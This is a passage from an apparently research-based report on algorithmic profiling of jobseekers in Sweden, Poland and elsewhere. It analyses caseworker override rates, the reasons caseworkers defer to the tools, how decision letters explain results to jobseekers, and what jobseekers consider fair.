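Some overrides were also much harder than others. Caseworkers needed a committee's approval to move anyone into job search assistance from either of the other categories. The service strongly advised against moving people out of job search assistance, and required a reason. Caseworkers could otherwise decide freely. If Marta had registered in Sweden in 2022, the tool would probably have recommended independent search. Her caseworker could have sent her to intensive support immediately, but would have needed a committee's approval for job search assistance.

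The pattern of decisions fits these rules. The table covers 131,363 cases, slightly more than Rambjer's main analysis:

| Tool recommended | Caseworker chose independent search | Caseworker chose job search assistance | Caseworker chose intensive support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent search | 107,865 | 0 | 10,953 |
| Job search assistance | 2,798 | 2,262 | 2,008 |
| Intensive support | 4,034 | 0 | 1,443 |

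Caseworkers made no overrides into coaching, which needed a committee's approval, but they moved almost 11,000 people from independent search straight to intensive support. This does not prove that they were substituting intensive support for coaching, because many of these people may have needed training and most had not been unemployed long enough to qualify for coaching. Still, an override rate partly reflects how easy the service makes each kind of override.

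In April 2023, the service replaced the tool with one that classified 74.9 per cent of outcomes correctly. It also abolished the committee and began showing caseworkers which inputs had most influenced the prediction. Because it made these changes together, a simple comparison of override rates before and after could not separate their effects.

### What 130,705 decisions show about deference

Rambjer's main analysis covers 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made in 2022. Jobseekers booked a time online for a remote meeting, and the service then allocated the meetings among caseworkers in no systematic way, so nobody could choose a lenient caseworker. The jobseekers' characteristics strongly predicted their scores but were almost unrelated to the habits of the caseworker they met. Differences in results between caseworkers should therefore come from what the caseworkers did, much as in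 an experiment.

The sample leaves out some of the people with the weakest prospects, including those who had previously been unemployed for a long time. It also leaves out everyone under 25 and people who were served at local offices because they needed an interpreter or could not register online.

Rambjer simplified the comparison by merging the two kinds of support, so that each person either got a programme or searched for work independently. By this measure, caseworkers departed from the tool's recommendation in about 13 per cent of cases. They overrode it 9.3 per cent of the time when it recommended independent search, but 53.7 per cent of the time when it recommended a programme. Overrides put roughly 11,000 people into programmes and kept about 6,500 out.

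Cases near the cut-off provide better evidence on deference. People just above and just below it have nearly the same score, so they should be much alike, but the tool gives them opposite recommendations. The share recommended for independent search jumps from 0 to 95 per cent at the cut-off. If caseworkers deferred, the share they left to search alone would jump too, but it does not. The recommendation seems to have made no difference to their decisions in borderline cases. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, changed their decisions when a recommendation was added to information they already had.

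One weakness of the finding is that Rambjer had to infer many decisions from what happened next, because the service kept no single record of them. Rambjer counted people as assigned to a programme if they started one within three months or their caseworker referred them to a local office, and usually counted the rest as searching alone. If a caseworker followed a recommendation for intensive support but the course was full until the spring, the decision would look like an override. Such delays could inflate the 53.7 per cent figure and hide a jump at the cut-off.

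Caseworkers had to record a reason only when they departed from a recommendation for job search assistance, and they did so 3,161 times. Even if all of these cases were among the roughly 17,500 overrides in the main analysis, more than four in five of those overrides would have no recorded reason.

The overrides also exclude cases in which new information changed the recommendation itself. Caseworkers could correct an input and run the tool again, as Marta's did with her wrist. The recommendation changed in about 5 per cent of first meetings where a caseworker reran the tool.

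### How to judge a decision that changes its own outcome

The service wanted to give programmes to the people least likely to find work without them. If caseworkers do this well, many of the people they leave to search alone will find jobs. Rambjer therefore compared the share of those left to search alone who found full-time work within six months with the share who would have done so if the tool had chosen who searched alone.

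The comparison is difficult because caseworkers sent some people to a programme when the tool would have sent them to none. Nobody knows whether they would have found work without the programme. Excluding them would distort the comparison, because caseworkers did not choose them at random.

Rambjer used a method that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed for bail decisions. It relies on the fact that caseworkers had similar clients but differed in strictness, leaving between 71 and 97 per cent of them to search alone. The steps are:

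1. Choose a cut-off and keep only the people who score above it, all of whom the tool would leave to search alone.
2. Within this group, work out for each caseworker the share she left alone (*R*) and the share of those people who found work (*M*).
3. Fit a straight line through the caseworkers' results.
4. Extend the line to the point where *R* is 100 per cent. This estimates how many people in the group would have found work if a caseworker had left all of them alone, as the tool would have done.
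5. Repeat this for other cut-offs, then compare each caseworker with the tool at the cut-off where both leave the same share of all jobseekers alone.

The line is

M = β₀ + β₁(R − 1)

and β₀ is the estimate for the tool, since the second term disappears when *R* is 1. Suppose that caseworkers who leave 80 per cent of the group alone see 60 per cent of those people find work, and that caseworkers who leave 90 per cent alone see 59 per cent. The line reaches 58 per cent when everyone is left alone, so that is the tool's estimated result. A caseworker who left the same share of all her clients alone, and saw 56.7 per cent of them find work, would be 1.3 points behind the tool.

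Rambjer found the same average gap. Caseworkers' decisions were 1.3 percentage points less needs-based than the tool's, and only 20 per cent of caseworkers did better than the tool. The raw employment rates among people not sent to a programme were almost identical, at 56.5 per cent under the caseworkers and an estimated 56.6 per cent under the tool. But this group was 87.4 per cent of people under the caseworkers and would have been 91 per cent under the tool. Because the caseworkers sent more people to programmes, those remaining should have found work more easily than the tool's group.

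But the tool did only 1.8 points better than choosing people at random, so the caseworkers lost most of a small advantage. In Rambjer's table they did half a point better than random choice, which fits the other two figures, but in her text they did half a point worse. The service had already reduced the tool's advantage by raising the cut-off over time, which shifted places from newer jobseekers at high risk to people who had been unemployed for longer. With a fixed cut-off, the tool would have done 2.8 points better than random choice, and fewer than 5 per cent of caseworkers would have done better than the tool.

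The result depends on the assumption that the straight line holds beyond the data. Rambjer also calculated the range of possible results by assuming the best and worst outcomes for the people whose outcomes were unknown. That range included both the caseworkers' result and the tool's, so without the straight line she could not have shown a difference between them.

### Whether the caseworkers were aiming at something else

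A gap of this kind does not prove that caseworkers are bad at predicting who will find work. They may have been trying to give places to the people who would gain most. Rambjer represents the choice with a weight α on need and 1 − α on benefit. If *p* is a person's chance of finding work alone and *g* is how much a programme would raise it, she should get a place when

α(1 − p) + (1 − α)g > s

where *s* depends on how many places there are. In the earlier example of two men whose chances would rise from 20 to 22 per cent and from 50 to 62, the first should get a single place when α is above a quarter, and the second when it is below. A caseworker who chose the second would look worse on Rambjer's measure even if she had predicted everything correctly.

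If caseworkers had been making this trade successfully, more people would have found work overall. To test this, Rambjer compared jobseekers who happened to meet caseworkers with different override rates. Having a caseworker with an average override rate, rather than one who never overrode the tool, lowered a person's chance of full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points and their earnings over that period by about 3 per cent.

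People on a course often stop looking for work until it ends, so an early loss might be followed by a later gain. Excluding people who were still in a programme reduced the estimated loss only slightly. After twelve months the difference in employment was about half as large and no longer statistically significant, though earnings over the year were still about 3 per cent lower. Only about half the cases had a twelve-month follow-up, and the benefits of a long training course might take more than a year to appear. The separate estimates were too imprecise for Rambjer to tell whether the harm came from putting people into programmes or keeping them out.

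The recorded reasons suggest that overrides varied a great deal in quality. The table covers people for whom the tool recommended job search assistance but whose caseworker left them to search alone. It compares the share who found work with the 55.6 per cent that Rambjer would expect if caseworkers had chosen at random:

| Reason recorded | People | Difference in share finding work |
|---|---|---|
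| Already working somewhat, or about to start a job | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 points |
| Already getting help from a body run by employers and unions | 295 | −16.5 points |
| On the board of a company | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Jobseeker declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 points |

When caseworkers said that someone had good prospects of finding work, they were right more often than chance would explain. These people had usually been unemployed for at least six months, so the caseworker had more information about them than at a first meeting. Having to give a reason may also have made caseworkers more careful.

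In most of the overrides in the table, the caseworker was applying an eligibility rule rather than disagreeing with the prediction. The service's guidelines generally excluded people who were about to start a job, sat on a company board or were already getting help elsewhere. The tool did not account for these exclusions, so the caseworker had to apply them. If she turned away a struggling company director, her decisions would look less needs-based even though she was following the rules. But recommendations for job search assistance were only a small part of the total, so these cases cannot explain the whole gap.

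The 20 per cent of caseworkers who outperformed the tool had no more experience than the others and earned similar pay. They overrode it in 12.2 per cent of cases, compared with 13.9 per cent for the others. Their clients' employment rate after six months was about five percentage points higher, but Rambjer had sorted the caseworkers by how many of their clients found work, so this difference is weaker evidence of skill than it seems.

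### Natives and immigrants

The tool recommended programmes for 16.1 per cent of immigrants and 6.6 per cent of people born in Sweden. Caseworkers narrowed the gap almost entirely by giving more places to natives:

| Group | Tool's recommendation | Caseworkers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Natives | 6.6% | 12.7% |
| Immigrants | 16.1% | 15.3% |
| Men | 8.4% | 14.3% |
| Women | 9.7% | 12.3% |

Rambjer concludes that the tool was biased in favour of immigrants and that caseworkers reduced this bias. But caseworkers also created what she counts as a bias against women.

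These conclusions depend on Rambjer's definition of bias. She treats an allocation as fair when the share of each group that gets a place is inversely proportional to the group's average chance of finding work. If natives had a 60 per cent chance on average and immigrants 50, immigrants should get programmes 1.2 times as often. But programmes go to the people with the lowest chances, and groups with similar averages can differ much more at the bottom. Suppose that 5 per cent of natives and 12 per cent of immigrants had almost no prospect of work. A tool that identified all of them correctly would recommend programmes for immigrants 2.4 times as often, which is bias by her definition. The shares alone therefore do not prove that the Swedish tool exaggerated the gap, though it may well have done so, as she argues.

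Natives who met a caseworker with an average override rate were about 1.6 percentage points less likely to be in full-time work after six months than those whose caseworker never overrode the tool. For immigrants, the estimated reduction was about 0.9 points, but this estimate is imprecise and could be due to chance. Rambjer interprets these results as showing that overrides harmed natives but did not affect immigrants. However, the difference between the two groups could also be due to chance, so the data do not show that overrides affected them differently.

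### Useful information and harmful overrides

The Swedish results appear to conflict with evidence from Flanders. Sebastian Ernst, Andreas Mueller and Johannes Spinnewijn reported in 2024 that Flemish counsellors have useful information about jobseekers that the service's risk score lacks. Rambjer objects that their study did not account for the effect of counsellors' decisions on whether people found work. The same problem affected the accuracy figures from the Portuguese trial.

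The Flemish finding, if right, is compatible with the Swedish one. A caseworker may know something important about a few people and still override the tool for many others. Suppose she overrides it 100 times. In 20 cases she has learned a fact that the tool lacks, and she is right in 16 of them. In the other 80 she has only a general impression, and she is right in 32. She has useful information about some people, but 52 of her 100 overrides are mistakes. The Swedish caseworkers who recorded a good chance of work as their reason seem to have been in a situation similar to her first 20 cases.

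An employment service could therefore gain more by finding out which overrides rest on new facts than by changing the number of overrides. Requiring caseworkers to give a short reason for each override would help, even if the extra work deterred some overrides.

### Why the two rates are not comparable

It is tempting to conclude that Swedish caseworkers, who overrode 13 per cent of recommendations, were over twenty times as independent as Polish ones, who overrode 0.58 per cent. But the two figures do not count the same thing:

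| | Poland, 2014 | Sweden, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an override | Changing the profile in the software | Giving a programme against the tool's advice, or withholding one, often inferred from whether the person started one |
| Who enters the answers | The caseworker, during an interview | The jobseeker, online, with later corrections by the caseworker |
| What an override requires | A justification every time | Usually nothing, but a reason or a committee's approval in some cases |
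| How long the system had been in use | A few months | About two years |

The first difference is probably the most important. A Polish caseworker who left a man in profile II but never found him a place on a course had accepted the system's result. If a man in Sweden was recommended for intensive support but did not start a programme within three months, Rambjer's method would normally count an override. Because Poland had so few programmes, the same method might have produced a high override rate there even if caseworkers had done nothing differently.

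The Swedish override rate also depends on how often the tool made each kind of recommendation. It recommended independent search in about 91 per cent of cases, and caseworkers usually accepted that. If it had recommended a programme for half of all jobseekers, and caseworkers had overridden each kind of recommendation as often as before, the overall rate would have been about 31 per cent instead of 13, without caseworkers being any more independent.

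## What caseworkers say about questioning the system

Override rates don't show why caseworkers leave a result unchanged, so researchers have interviewed caseworkers and watched them work. Many caseworkers say they disagreed with the system, and the reasons they give for letting its results stand often have little to do with trusting computers. Some also describe getting the outcome they wanted without overriding the system.

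### Why Polish caseworkers left profiles alone

Polish staff corrected fewer than 4 per cent of profiles, although they thought poorly of the system. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's evaluation, 80 per cent of local offices wanted it changed. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why staff so rarely corrected profiles. They trace the reluctance to national policy, the way offices worked and differences between caseworkers.

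The ministry told caseworkers that they could change a profile, but it also wanted uniform decisions, and its software discouraged changes. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) describes a warning, highlighted in green, that the system registered every change. The ministry could also inspect the justification for each change. The article quotes staff from at least three offices but does not state how many people the researchers interviewed.

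Under the ministry's handbook, caseworkers could change a profile if a person's attitude and answers did not seem to match. This rule treats an override as a way to catch people who lie, and gives little encouragement to a caseworker who believes the person but thinks the score is wrong.

Typing a justification took time and left a record, so it is hard to tell whether workload or fear of blame discouraged caseworkers from making corrections. The ministry later added ready-made reasons, which made justifying a correction quicker but still left a record. If time had been the only obstacle, corrections should have become common. They stayed below 4 per cent, although they may still have risen a lot after the first half-year.

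Caseworkers' complaints about lack of time are easy to believe. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. One short-staffed office reported that interviews lasted about seven minutes and that it handled 60 to 70 people a day, or seven to eight hours of interviews. According to the ministry's own figures, the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the caseworker had to ask. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less.

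Interviews this short could lower the override rate because they leave no time to write a justification and give the jobseeker little chance to say anything that conflicts with the profile. A caseworker who asks Marta sixteen questions in five minutes may have no reason to disagree with the profile, because she has never heard about the software.

Local managers also mattered. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe them as intermediaries between national policy and staff, and AlgorithmWatch reports that caseworkers used the system very differently depending on office culture. These differences would help explain why some offices changed no profiles at all. A general tendency to trust computers would not explain that by itself.

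Caseworkers also differed in how much responsibility they took for decisions. In a mixed-methods study of Portuguese counsellors, Zejnilović and colleagues distinguish between detachment from a decision and attachment to it. Roughly, a detached counsellor treats the rating as the system's responsibility, while an attached one treats it as her own. This may explain why the same requirement affects colleagues differently, since a caseworker who regards the decision as hers has more reason to spend ten minutes justifying a change.

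### Choosing the answers instead of changing the result

Polish caseworkers could also influence a jobseeker's profile by choosing which of the listed answers to record. The ministry advised them to hide the list from the jobseeker. One experienced counsellor said she had to "steer" the conversation when she asked what people were ready to do to improve their chances. If a jobseeker said he would commute three hours a day for high enough pay, the caseworker had to decide whether this counted as readiness to commute.

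Homelessness, which had no entry on the list, was a harder case. In the 2018 article, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report three ways of dealing with it:

- Some caseworkers picked the nearest option. One ticked "too much competition" if she thought that the only problem was the lack of a registered address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if the person was dirty.
- Others looked for a second problem that the list did include, such as poor health.
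- Others made sure that the person ended up in profile III, whatever the score.

Workarounds can also harm jobseekers. The last of these cut people off from most programmes. It also hid the reason for the decision, because the answers in the file would not mention homelessness.

Some caseworkers did not want to correct a profile III result. One said the result saved her from wasting her own time and the jobseeker's, and left her more time for people she could help. Staff in her office saw people in profile III as rarely as twice a year, and people in profile II as often as once a week. They believed most people in profile III had registered only to get free health insurance. For a caseworker who thinks this, the result confirms her opinion and reduces her workload. She looks deferential in the records, but she may be following the system because it suits her.

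Managers could also get around a profile without changing it. Offices could give people in profile I extra help in exceptional cases, and one senior manager told staff to do this for motivated clients, which the manager called "picking raisins". These clients would probably find work and improve the office's results, on which bonuses depended. A count of overrides would miss these cases, although the office had decided who got a course for reasons the algorithm did not consider.

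### Swedish officials and unexplained results

In Sweden, caseworkers had less control over the data but complained more about not understanding the results. *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson, 2024) draws on 15 interviews from 2021, about half with managers and strategists at the employment service and the rest with caseworkers, so the caseworkers' views come from only seven or eight people.

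One of these caseworkers said the tool rated some university graduates with relevant experience as too far from the labour market for coaching, and some people with little schooling or experience as too close. The caseworker called such results insane. The programme began as a pilot in 32 municipalities in March 2020, and *Krom* (Bennmarker, Lundin and colleagues, 2021), an evaluation of it, records similar complaints. All the officials interviewed for the evaluation said the tool's decisions often conflicted with their own judgement.

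A result that looks absurd can still be right, as the Portuguese trial suggested for graduates. Swedish caseworkers needed to know what a result was based on to judge whether the tool had made a mistake. Berman and colleagues quote a Swedish caseworker from another study who said that staff discussed how the system worked but could not figure out why it had refused a client.

The service gave caseworkers little information beyond the recommended category. Berman and colleagues describe a ranked list of ten factors beside the recommendation, but according to Rambjer, the service began showing such factors only after these interviews. The list came from LIME, a method that approximates how the model reaches a prediction and can give different explanations for the same prediction. The service had also programmed the list to always put length of unemployment first, even when other factors mattered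 more.

The service sometimes reversed the tool's result at random for people near a cut-off so that it could study the programme's effects. If a caseworker tried to work out why two similar clients had received opposite recommendations, the difference might have been due to chance.

This uncertainty probably made caseworkers more reluctant to ask a committee to approve an exception. It is hard to argue for an exception without knowing whether the tool has overlooked something or already taken it into account. The interviews do not show how often caseworkers considered asking the committee and decided against it.

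Most of the interviewees thought the tool's decisions were often wrong but justified accepting them on the grounds that they were "legally certain", by which they mainly meant uniform and impartial. As one caseworker put it, everyone gets the same kind of assessment. Only one interviewee said that legal certainty required the service to take account of a person's particular circumstances.

This reason differs from automation bias, because these officials did not believe the tool was right. In Leventhal's terms, they put consistency ahead of accuracy and correctability. They may hold this view sincerely, or may have adopted it to reconcile themselves to a rule they could not change. One manager went further and said the assessment should rest on data rather than "on what we ask the person". A caseworker who disregarded a jobseeker's account would have been doing what this manager wanted.

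One caseworker said that staff could no longer make their own assessments. The records for 2022 only partly support this, because caseworkers overrode the tool in thousands of cases that did not need approval. The interviews took place a year earlier and concerned the coaching programme, so they may be accurate about decisions on that programme but understate caseworkers' freedom in general.

Caseworkers responded differently to an earlier Swedish tool. *En profilfråga*, a 2014 report by Assadi, found that they were sceptical of it at first and later became more neutral. They and their managers considered it useful as support, provided that it did not replace professional judgement. When the tool's result conflicted with a caseworker's own judgement, the caseworker's judgement usually counted for more. With the later tool, caseworkers were instructed to follow the result, and a committee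 had to approve exceptions. This suggests that the rules explain the different responses, although the tools also differed, and caseworkers in the earlier study may have overstated their independence.

### French and Danish caseworkers

Advisers at the French public employment service used its profiling tools in different ways. Alizée Delpierre, Didier Demazière and Hajar El Fatihi interviewed and observed them when the service was still called Pôle emploi. *Algorithmic Profiling in Public Employment Services* (Sirman-Winkler, Szafran and Wang, 2024), a review of nine qualitative studies, summarises the results. Some advisers ignored the tools and entered the data only after they had made up their minds. Others used the tools to check their own diagnosis, and a third group left most of the diagnosis to the tools.

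Observation is especially useful here because all three groups could leave similar files. If an adviser decides first and enters the data afterwards, her decision may match the tool's result even though the tool did not influence her.

Older advisers with public-service status were the most reluctant to use the tools. Newer recruits got nine days of training, which focused on the computer systems and no longer included social science. Delpierre and her colleagues link the growing acceptance of profiling to these changes in recruitment and employment status. Managers had also stopped using the word "profiling", a source of tension, and added reasons to the scores. Because age, contract and training changed together, the study cannot separate their effects. Still, an adviser who has never learned to diagnose a jobseeker's problems without the software has little basis for disagreeing with it.

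In a 2021 interview study that Sirman-Winkler and colleagues review, caseworkers at a Danish municipal job centre doubted that anyone should predict people's futures. They thought that only people could judge someone's character or good faith, and that nobody should reduce such judgements to a list. Making the model more accurate would not resolve their objection, which is to prediction itself.

They also added information that the official categories left out, such as a person's mental illness. In another Danish job centre, a caseworker kept a separate Word document on every client because the official system could not display several notes at once. These notes help whoever reads them, but an algorithm that uses only the official fields misses them, so the information can affect the decision only if the caseworker is free to act on it.

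Ammitzbøll Flügge and colleagues held a workshop with 35 Danish caseworkers and interviewed five job-placement specialists. The caseworkers saw AI as valuable when it could strengthen their case to management for extra resources, or to an unemployed person they were assigning to a programme. A caseworker who uses a recommendation in this way has already made her decision and wants support for it. She would probably cite recommendations that supported her decision and say less about those that did not, which would be selective adherence. A jobseeker who objected to the programme would then have to contest the recommendation as well as the caseworker's decision.

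### Biases that caseworkers cannot report

Taken at face value, these interviews suggest that automation bias is a minor cause of deference. Caseworkers talk about logged changes, short meetings, managers and approval rules. Sztandar-Sztanderska argues that earlier research focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected such circumstances. The interviews give good reason to take these circumstances seriously.

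Interviews with caseworkers are a poor way to measure automation bias. A caseworker who never asked about Marta's wrist because the system had flagged nothing doesn't know she missed anything, so she can't tell an interviewer about it. She can describe only the disagreements she noticed, and in those cases the system had not persuaded her. The Los Angeles caseworkers could not tell how accurate their chatbot was, so their accounts of how much they should have relied on it would probably have been unreliable.

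A few accounts do fit automation bias. The French advisers who left most of the diagnosis to the tools are one example, though poor training could also explain their behaviour. *Decision-supporting algorithms in the public sector* (Næsborg-Andersen, Hammerslev and Ullits, 2023) uses a report on Danish caseworkers' experiences with risk assessments of newly unemployed people to examine how automation bias can affect the reasons officials give. It raises the legal concern that officials may come to rely on an output without being able to reason their way to it. Neither study measures how often this happens.

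Caseworkers also have reasons to present themselves well. It is more comfortable to say "the rules prevented me" than "I did not think about it". The Swedish caseworker who called the tool's results insane also claimed never to have made such mistakes.

Berman and colleagues report the Swedish service's test of how well its caseworkers predict long-term unemployment. Of the people who went on to have long spells of unemployment, caseworkers identified about 10 per cent and a simple statistical model about 60 per cent. The model also raised more false alarms, at about 15 per cent compared with 3 per cent for caseworkers. Adding caseworkers' assessments of motivation and competence to the model did not improve it. A caseworker's confidence is therefore weak evidence that she would have decided better than the tool, although any particular complaint about the tool could still be right.

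Caseworkers' statements about rules are easier to check than their statements about their own judgement. The warning about logged changes appears in the Polish ministry's handbook, and the effect of the Swedish approval rule is visible in the records, so these explanations do not depend only on the caseworkers' accounts. Fear of supervisors is harder to confirm, because a caseworker may expect trouble that no supervisor intended to make.

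Recording discussions as they happen avoids some of these problems, because caseworkers do not have to reconstruct their reasons for a researcher months later. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing real child welfare cases. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. They were unlikely to change a decision to match a score, but the researchers found no principled resistance to the tool. However, caseworkers may still perform for their colleagues, and a bias that nobody voices will not appear in a transcript.

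Such recordings may become more useful as caseworkers start to use chatbots built on language models. AUTO-WELF (2025), a brief from a research project on automated welfare, lists these chatbots among the systems that caseworkers must adapt their work to. A caseworker who asks a chatbot whether a client qualifies for a course may get an answer but no official result to override. Unless the service saves the conversation, her account may be the only evidence of the chatbot's answer and of whether she questioned it.

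## What jobseekers are told, can say and regard as fair

A jobseeker needs to know the reasons for a recommendation before she can argue effectively against it. People in Sweden and Poland had little chance of working out those reasons, because of how the Swedish service worded its letters and because the Polish ministry kept the scoring secret.

### Reasons in Swedish decision letters

Berman (2024), in *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, analysed the letters that the Swedish service sent to jobseekers about its coaching programme, Prepare and match, when it used the first version of its tool. People who got a place received a letter with reasons, but those the service turned down got a written explanation only if they asked.

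Software produced these explanations by filling in a template, and the service told caseworkers not to change the text. In a typical letter, the service explained that it had used statistics to judge how near the person was to the job market, and that a coach would help her most. It then listed the main factors in the assessment: the length of her unemployment, her earlier unemployment, her city and her working time.

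The letter left out the facts behind these factors. A woman who reads "your city of residence" cannot tell whether the service has the right city on file, whether living there counted for or against her, or whether moving would help. The letter also used "we" and carried a caseworker's signature, so she would naturally assume that the caseworker had written the reasons. But a caseworker who followed the instructions could not mention anything the jobseeker had said at the meeting. Marta's explanation would have been the same whether her caseworker had thought hard about the missing software skills and decided they made no difference, or had not been listening.

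Berman compares this with a letter from the Swedish Social Insurance Agency about reducing a man's disability compensation. The agency explained that he had worked 24 hours a week since January, which was more than half-time, so it considered his ability to work much improved. He could reply that he had worked fewer hours, or that working them did not show much improvement, whereas the employment service's letter gave people nothing comparable to dispute.

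The service did not mention the cut-offs in its letters or on its website. It adjusted them from time to time, partly to keep the number of places within its budget, so whether someone was "too near to the job market" depended partly on how many places the service could pay for. A person could lose her chance of a place because a cut-off had moved, even though nothing in her own life had changed, and she would not learn this from the letter.

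The list of factors could also mislead people about why the service had refused them. Berman's example is an invented jobseeker aged 50 who has been unemployed for two weeks:

1. The model estimates that she has a 40 per cent chance of finding work within six months. Her age has lowered this estimate considerably.
2. The system compares the estimate with a cut-off that depends on how long she has been unemployed. After only two weeks, 40 per cent is enough to make her "too near to the job market", so the system recommends refusal.
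3. A separate program ranks the factors that most affected the estimate, and age is among them.
4. The template presents those factors as reasons for the refusal.

An example shows the error in the last step. Suppose that a younger person with the same file would have had a 55 per cent chance, and that the cut-off after two weeks is 20 per cent, as it was in 2022. The woman's age lowered her chance by 15 points, to 40 per cent, which brought her closer to getting help but left her above the cut-off. The letter implies that the service refused her partly because of her age, when her age actually made a refusal less likely.

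The short time she had been out of work decided her case. The letter lists length of unemployment first, but so did every other letter, so she cannot tell that it mattered more in her case than in anyone else's. She may well conclude that the service thinks 50-year-olds find work easily. If she complains that employers turn down people of her age, she will be telling the service something the model already takes into account, and she may leave out something it does not.

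The service could have told her in a clearer letter that her age made it harder to find work but that she had not been unemployed for long. It could also have used a model that is easier to explain. In its own tests, a simple linear model classified 66 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 68 per cent for the tool it used, and a combination of a small decision tree and six linear models reached 74 per cent. With a linear model, the service could have told people how many points each circumstance added or took away.

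Jobseekers might not like what a clear explanation reveals, but they would at least know what to object to. A Danish tool used only five variables, so the service could have explained any result in a sentence or two. For some people, that explanation would have included the fact that they were immigrants from a non-Western country.

Berman studied the wording of the letters and did not test how jobseekers understood them. Some readers may correctly infer what the letters leave out. For example, someone who has been unemployed for a month and learns that this made her "too near" to the job market will probably guess that a month counts as short.

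### Objecting in the meeting

The meeting gave Swedish jobseekers a better opportunity to disagree than the letter did. According to Rambjer, caseworkers had to let them say if they disagreed and explain why. The caseworker then had to consider whether those reasons affected the assessment of their prospects or their eligibility for a programme.

If the caseworker still thought a programme was right and the jobseeker still refused to take part, the caseworker was supposed to refer the case to a separate monitoring unit, which decided whether to impose a sanction. The official who heard the objection therefore did not punish the refusal. But the monitoring unit was not at the meeting, so unless it asked the jobseeker again, it relied on the caseworker's notes. The possibility of a sanction may also make jobseekers give up an argument early, even when they have a good case.

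Some objections succeeded, since 195 of the overrides recorded in 2022 were for people who had declined the programme. The records do not show how many people objected and then gave in.

The procedure works better for people who want to avoid a programme than for those who want to join one. Marta wants coaching, so being able to refuse a programme doesn't help her. Even if her caseworker listened to her objection and agreed with it, the caseworker would still need a committee's approval to give her a place.

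Jobseekers also received the reasons too late. When they registered, the service told them that profiling would be an important part of the decision, and its website listed the 26 kinds of information the tool used. But the service gave them reasons for their own result only in the letter, after the decision. Unless the caseworker explained the recommendation at the meeting, jobseekers had to argue against it without knowing what it was based on.

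A jobseeker who thought of a better argument afterwards could ask for another meeting at any time, and every six months the service reviewed people who were searching alone. She would probably meet a different caseworker, because nobody had a permanent one. That gave her a fresh hearing if the first caseworker had been dismissive, but she might have to explain everything again.

### Polish answers with points attached

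Most of the answers behind the Polish score came from the interview, where the caseworker matched what people said to a fixed list. Niklas counts 22 possible answers for the main obstacle to finding work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2020), in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, show how many points many such answers carried, from 0 for the most employable to 8 for the least.

Suppose a widow tells her caseworker that she registered because she and her children need health insurance, which comes with registration in Poland. She would not have come otherwise. She wants to work because she has a family to support, and she would take a job at the minimum wage if she could get there by bus. The caseworker turns this into four codes:

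| What she explains | Answer in the system | Points |
|---|---|---|
| She registered because the family needs insurance | Obtaining health insurance | 4 |
| She would not have come if she had been insured already | No, I wouldn't register | 4 |
| She would take a minimum-wage job on a bus route | To take the work under certain conditions | 1 |
| She has children to support | Providing for myself or my family | 1 |

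Her answers add 10 points. Another widow in the same position would get no points for saying that she came for help finding work, would have registered anyway, would accept any job at the minimum wage and likes to keep active. The difference comes partly from how frank each woman is and partly from how she describes her motives, and an employer could learn little from either about whether she can do a job.

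The extra points for her frankness can help or harm the first woman, depending on the rest of her score. People with more than 22 points went into profile II, and those with more than 59 went into profile III. If her other answers come to 15 points, the extra points raise her total to 25 and move her from profile I to profile II, where she can get more help. If her other answers come to 52, her total rises to 62 and she moves into profile III, where she loses most of that help.

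She could not have known this, because the ministry kept the questions and the points secret. The public learned the questions from a leak to an online magazine, and the points only after the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights group, won a court case. Niklas reports that jobseekers tried to game the system, but they had to guess which answers would help. They also didn't all want the same result. People in profile III kept their free health insurance without having to look for work, so someone who registered only for the insurance had a reason to aim for a high score.

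*Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services* (Scott, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that profiling in theory required jobseekers' consent, but those who refused lost their status as unemployed and, with it, their public healthcare. Jobseekers therefore could not safely stay silent, and had to give evidence in the interview without knowing how the service would judge it. Although they spoke a great deal, they had very little of what Thibaut and Walker call process control.

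The ministry had a reasonable aim, since critics of the earlier system had complained that local staff were inconsistent and favoured people with better skills. With fixed answer options and points, people who give the same answers get the same result. The method was also much easier to explain than Sweden's, because anyone who knew the points could add them up and see which answer had decided the result, but the ministry lost this advantage by keeping the points secret.

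### What jobseekers and the public call fair

Few researchers have asked unemployed people about profiling. Scott and colleagues held a workshop in Berlin in October 2021 with 13 unemployed migrants aged 27 to 57, most of them refugees. The participants discussed their experiences with the German service, reviewed a translation of the Dutch profiling questionnaire and suggested new services.

Participants valued talking to a person. Several praised helpful counsellors, and one got funding for a course after persuading a counsellor face to face. Others had worse experiences, including a woman who had to stand outside the door during her appointment. Meetings were also difficult for people who did not speak German well. They wanted interpreters, and some liked email because it gave them time to translate. Offering everyone a meeting may therefore still give some people little chance to explain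 themselves.

They also wanted counsellors to see them as whole people. One participant thought a computer could not judge the personal qualities that matter in service jobs. Another would accept praise or criticism as long as it was respectful and thorough.

Most of the jobseekers did not object to profiling if it helped them find suitable work, but they did not want the service to use a score to pressure people or deny them support. They assumed that profiling would resemble the skills assessments they had already taken. One thought a low score would make her give up, while another expected to learn from it. Services often introduce profiling to decide who goes without support, so the jobseekers were conditionally approving a different kind of tool.

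Scott and colleagues chose migrants because profiling may disadvantage them and because nobody usually asks for their views. But these 13 people were all on a training course that the service had paid for, so they had more reason than most to think well of their counsellors. No algorithm had refused them help either, since counsellors do the profiling in Germany. Jobseekers who had lost a place because of a score might have been much less relaxed about profiling.

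An earlier workshop brought together 37 researchers, officials, developers and campaigners. Delobelle, Scott and colleagues conclude from it in *Time to Question if We Should* that services should train counsellors to treat a system's results as open to challenge. They also suggest using the data to show someone with an unusual career what similar people tried and how it turned out. This would be closer to what the Berlin participants wanted than assigning jobseekers to a category.

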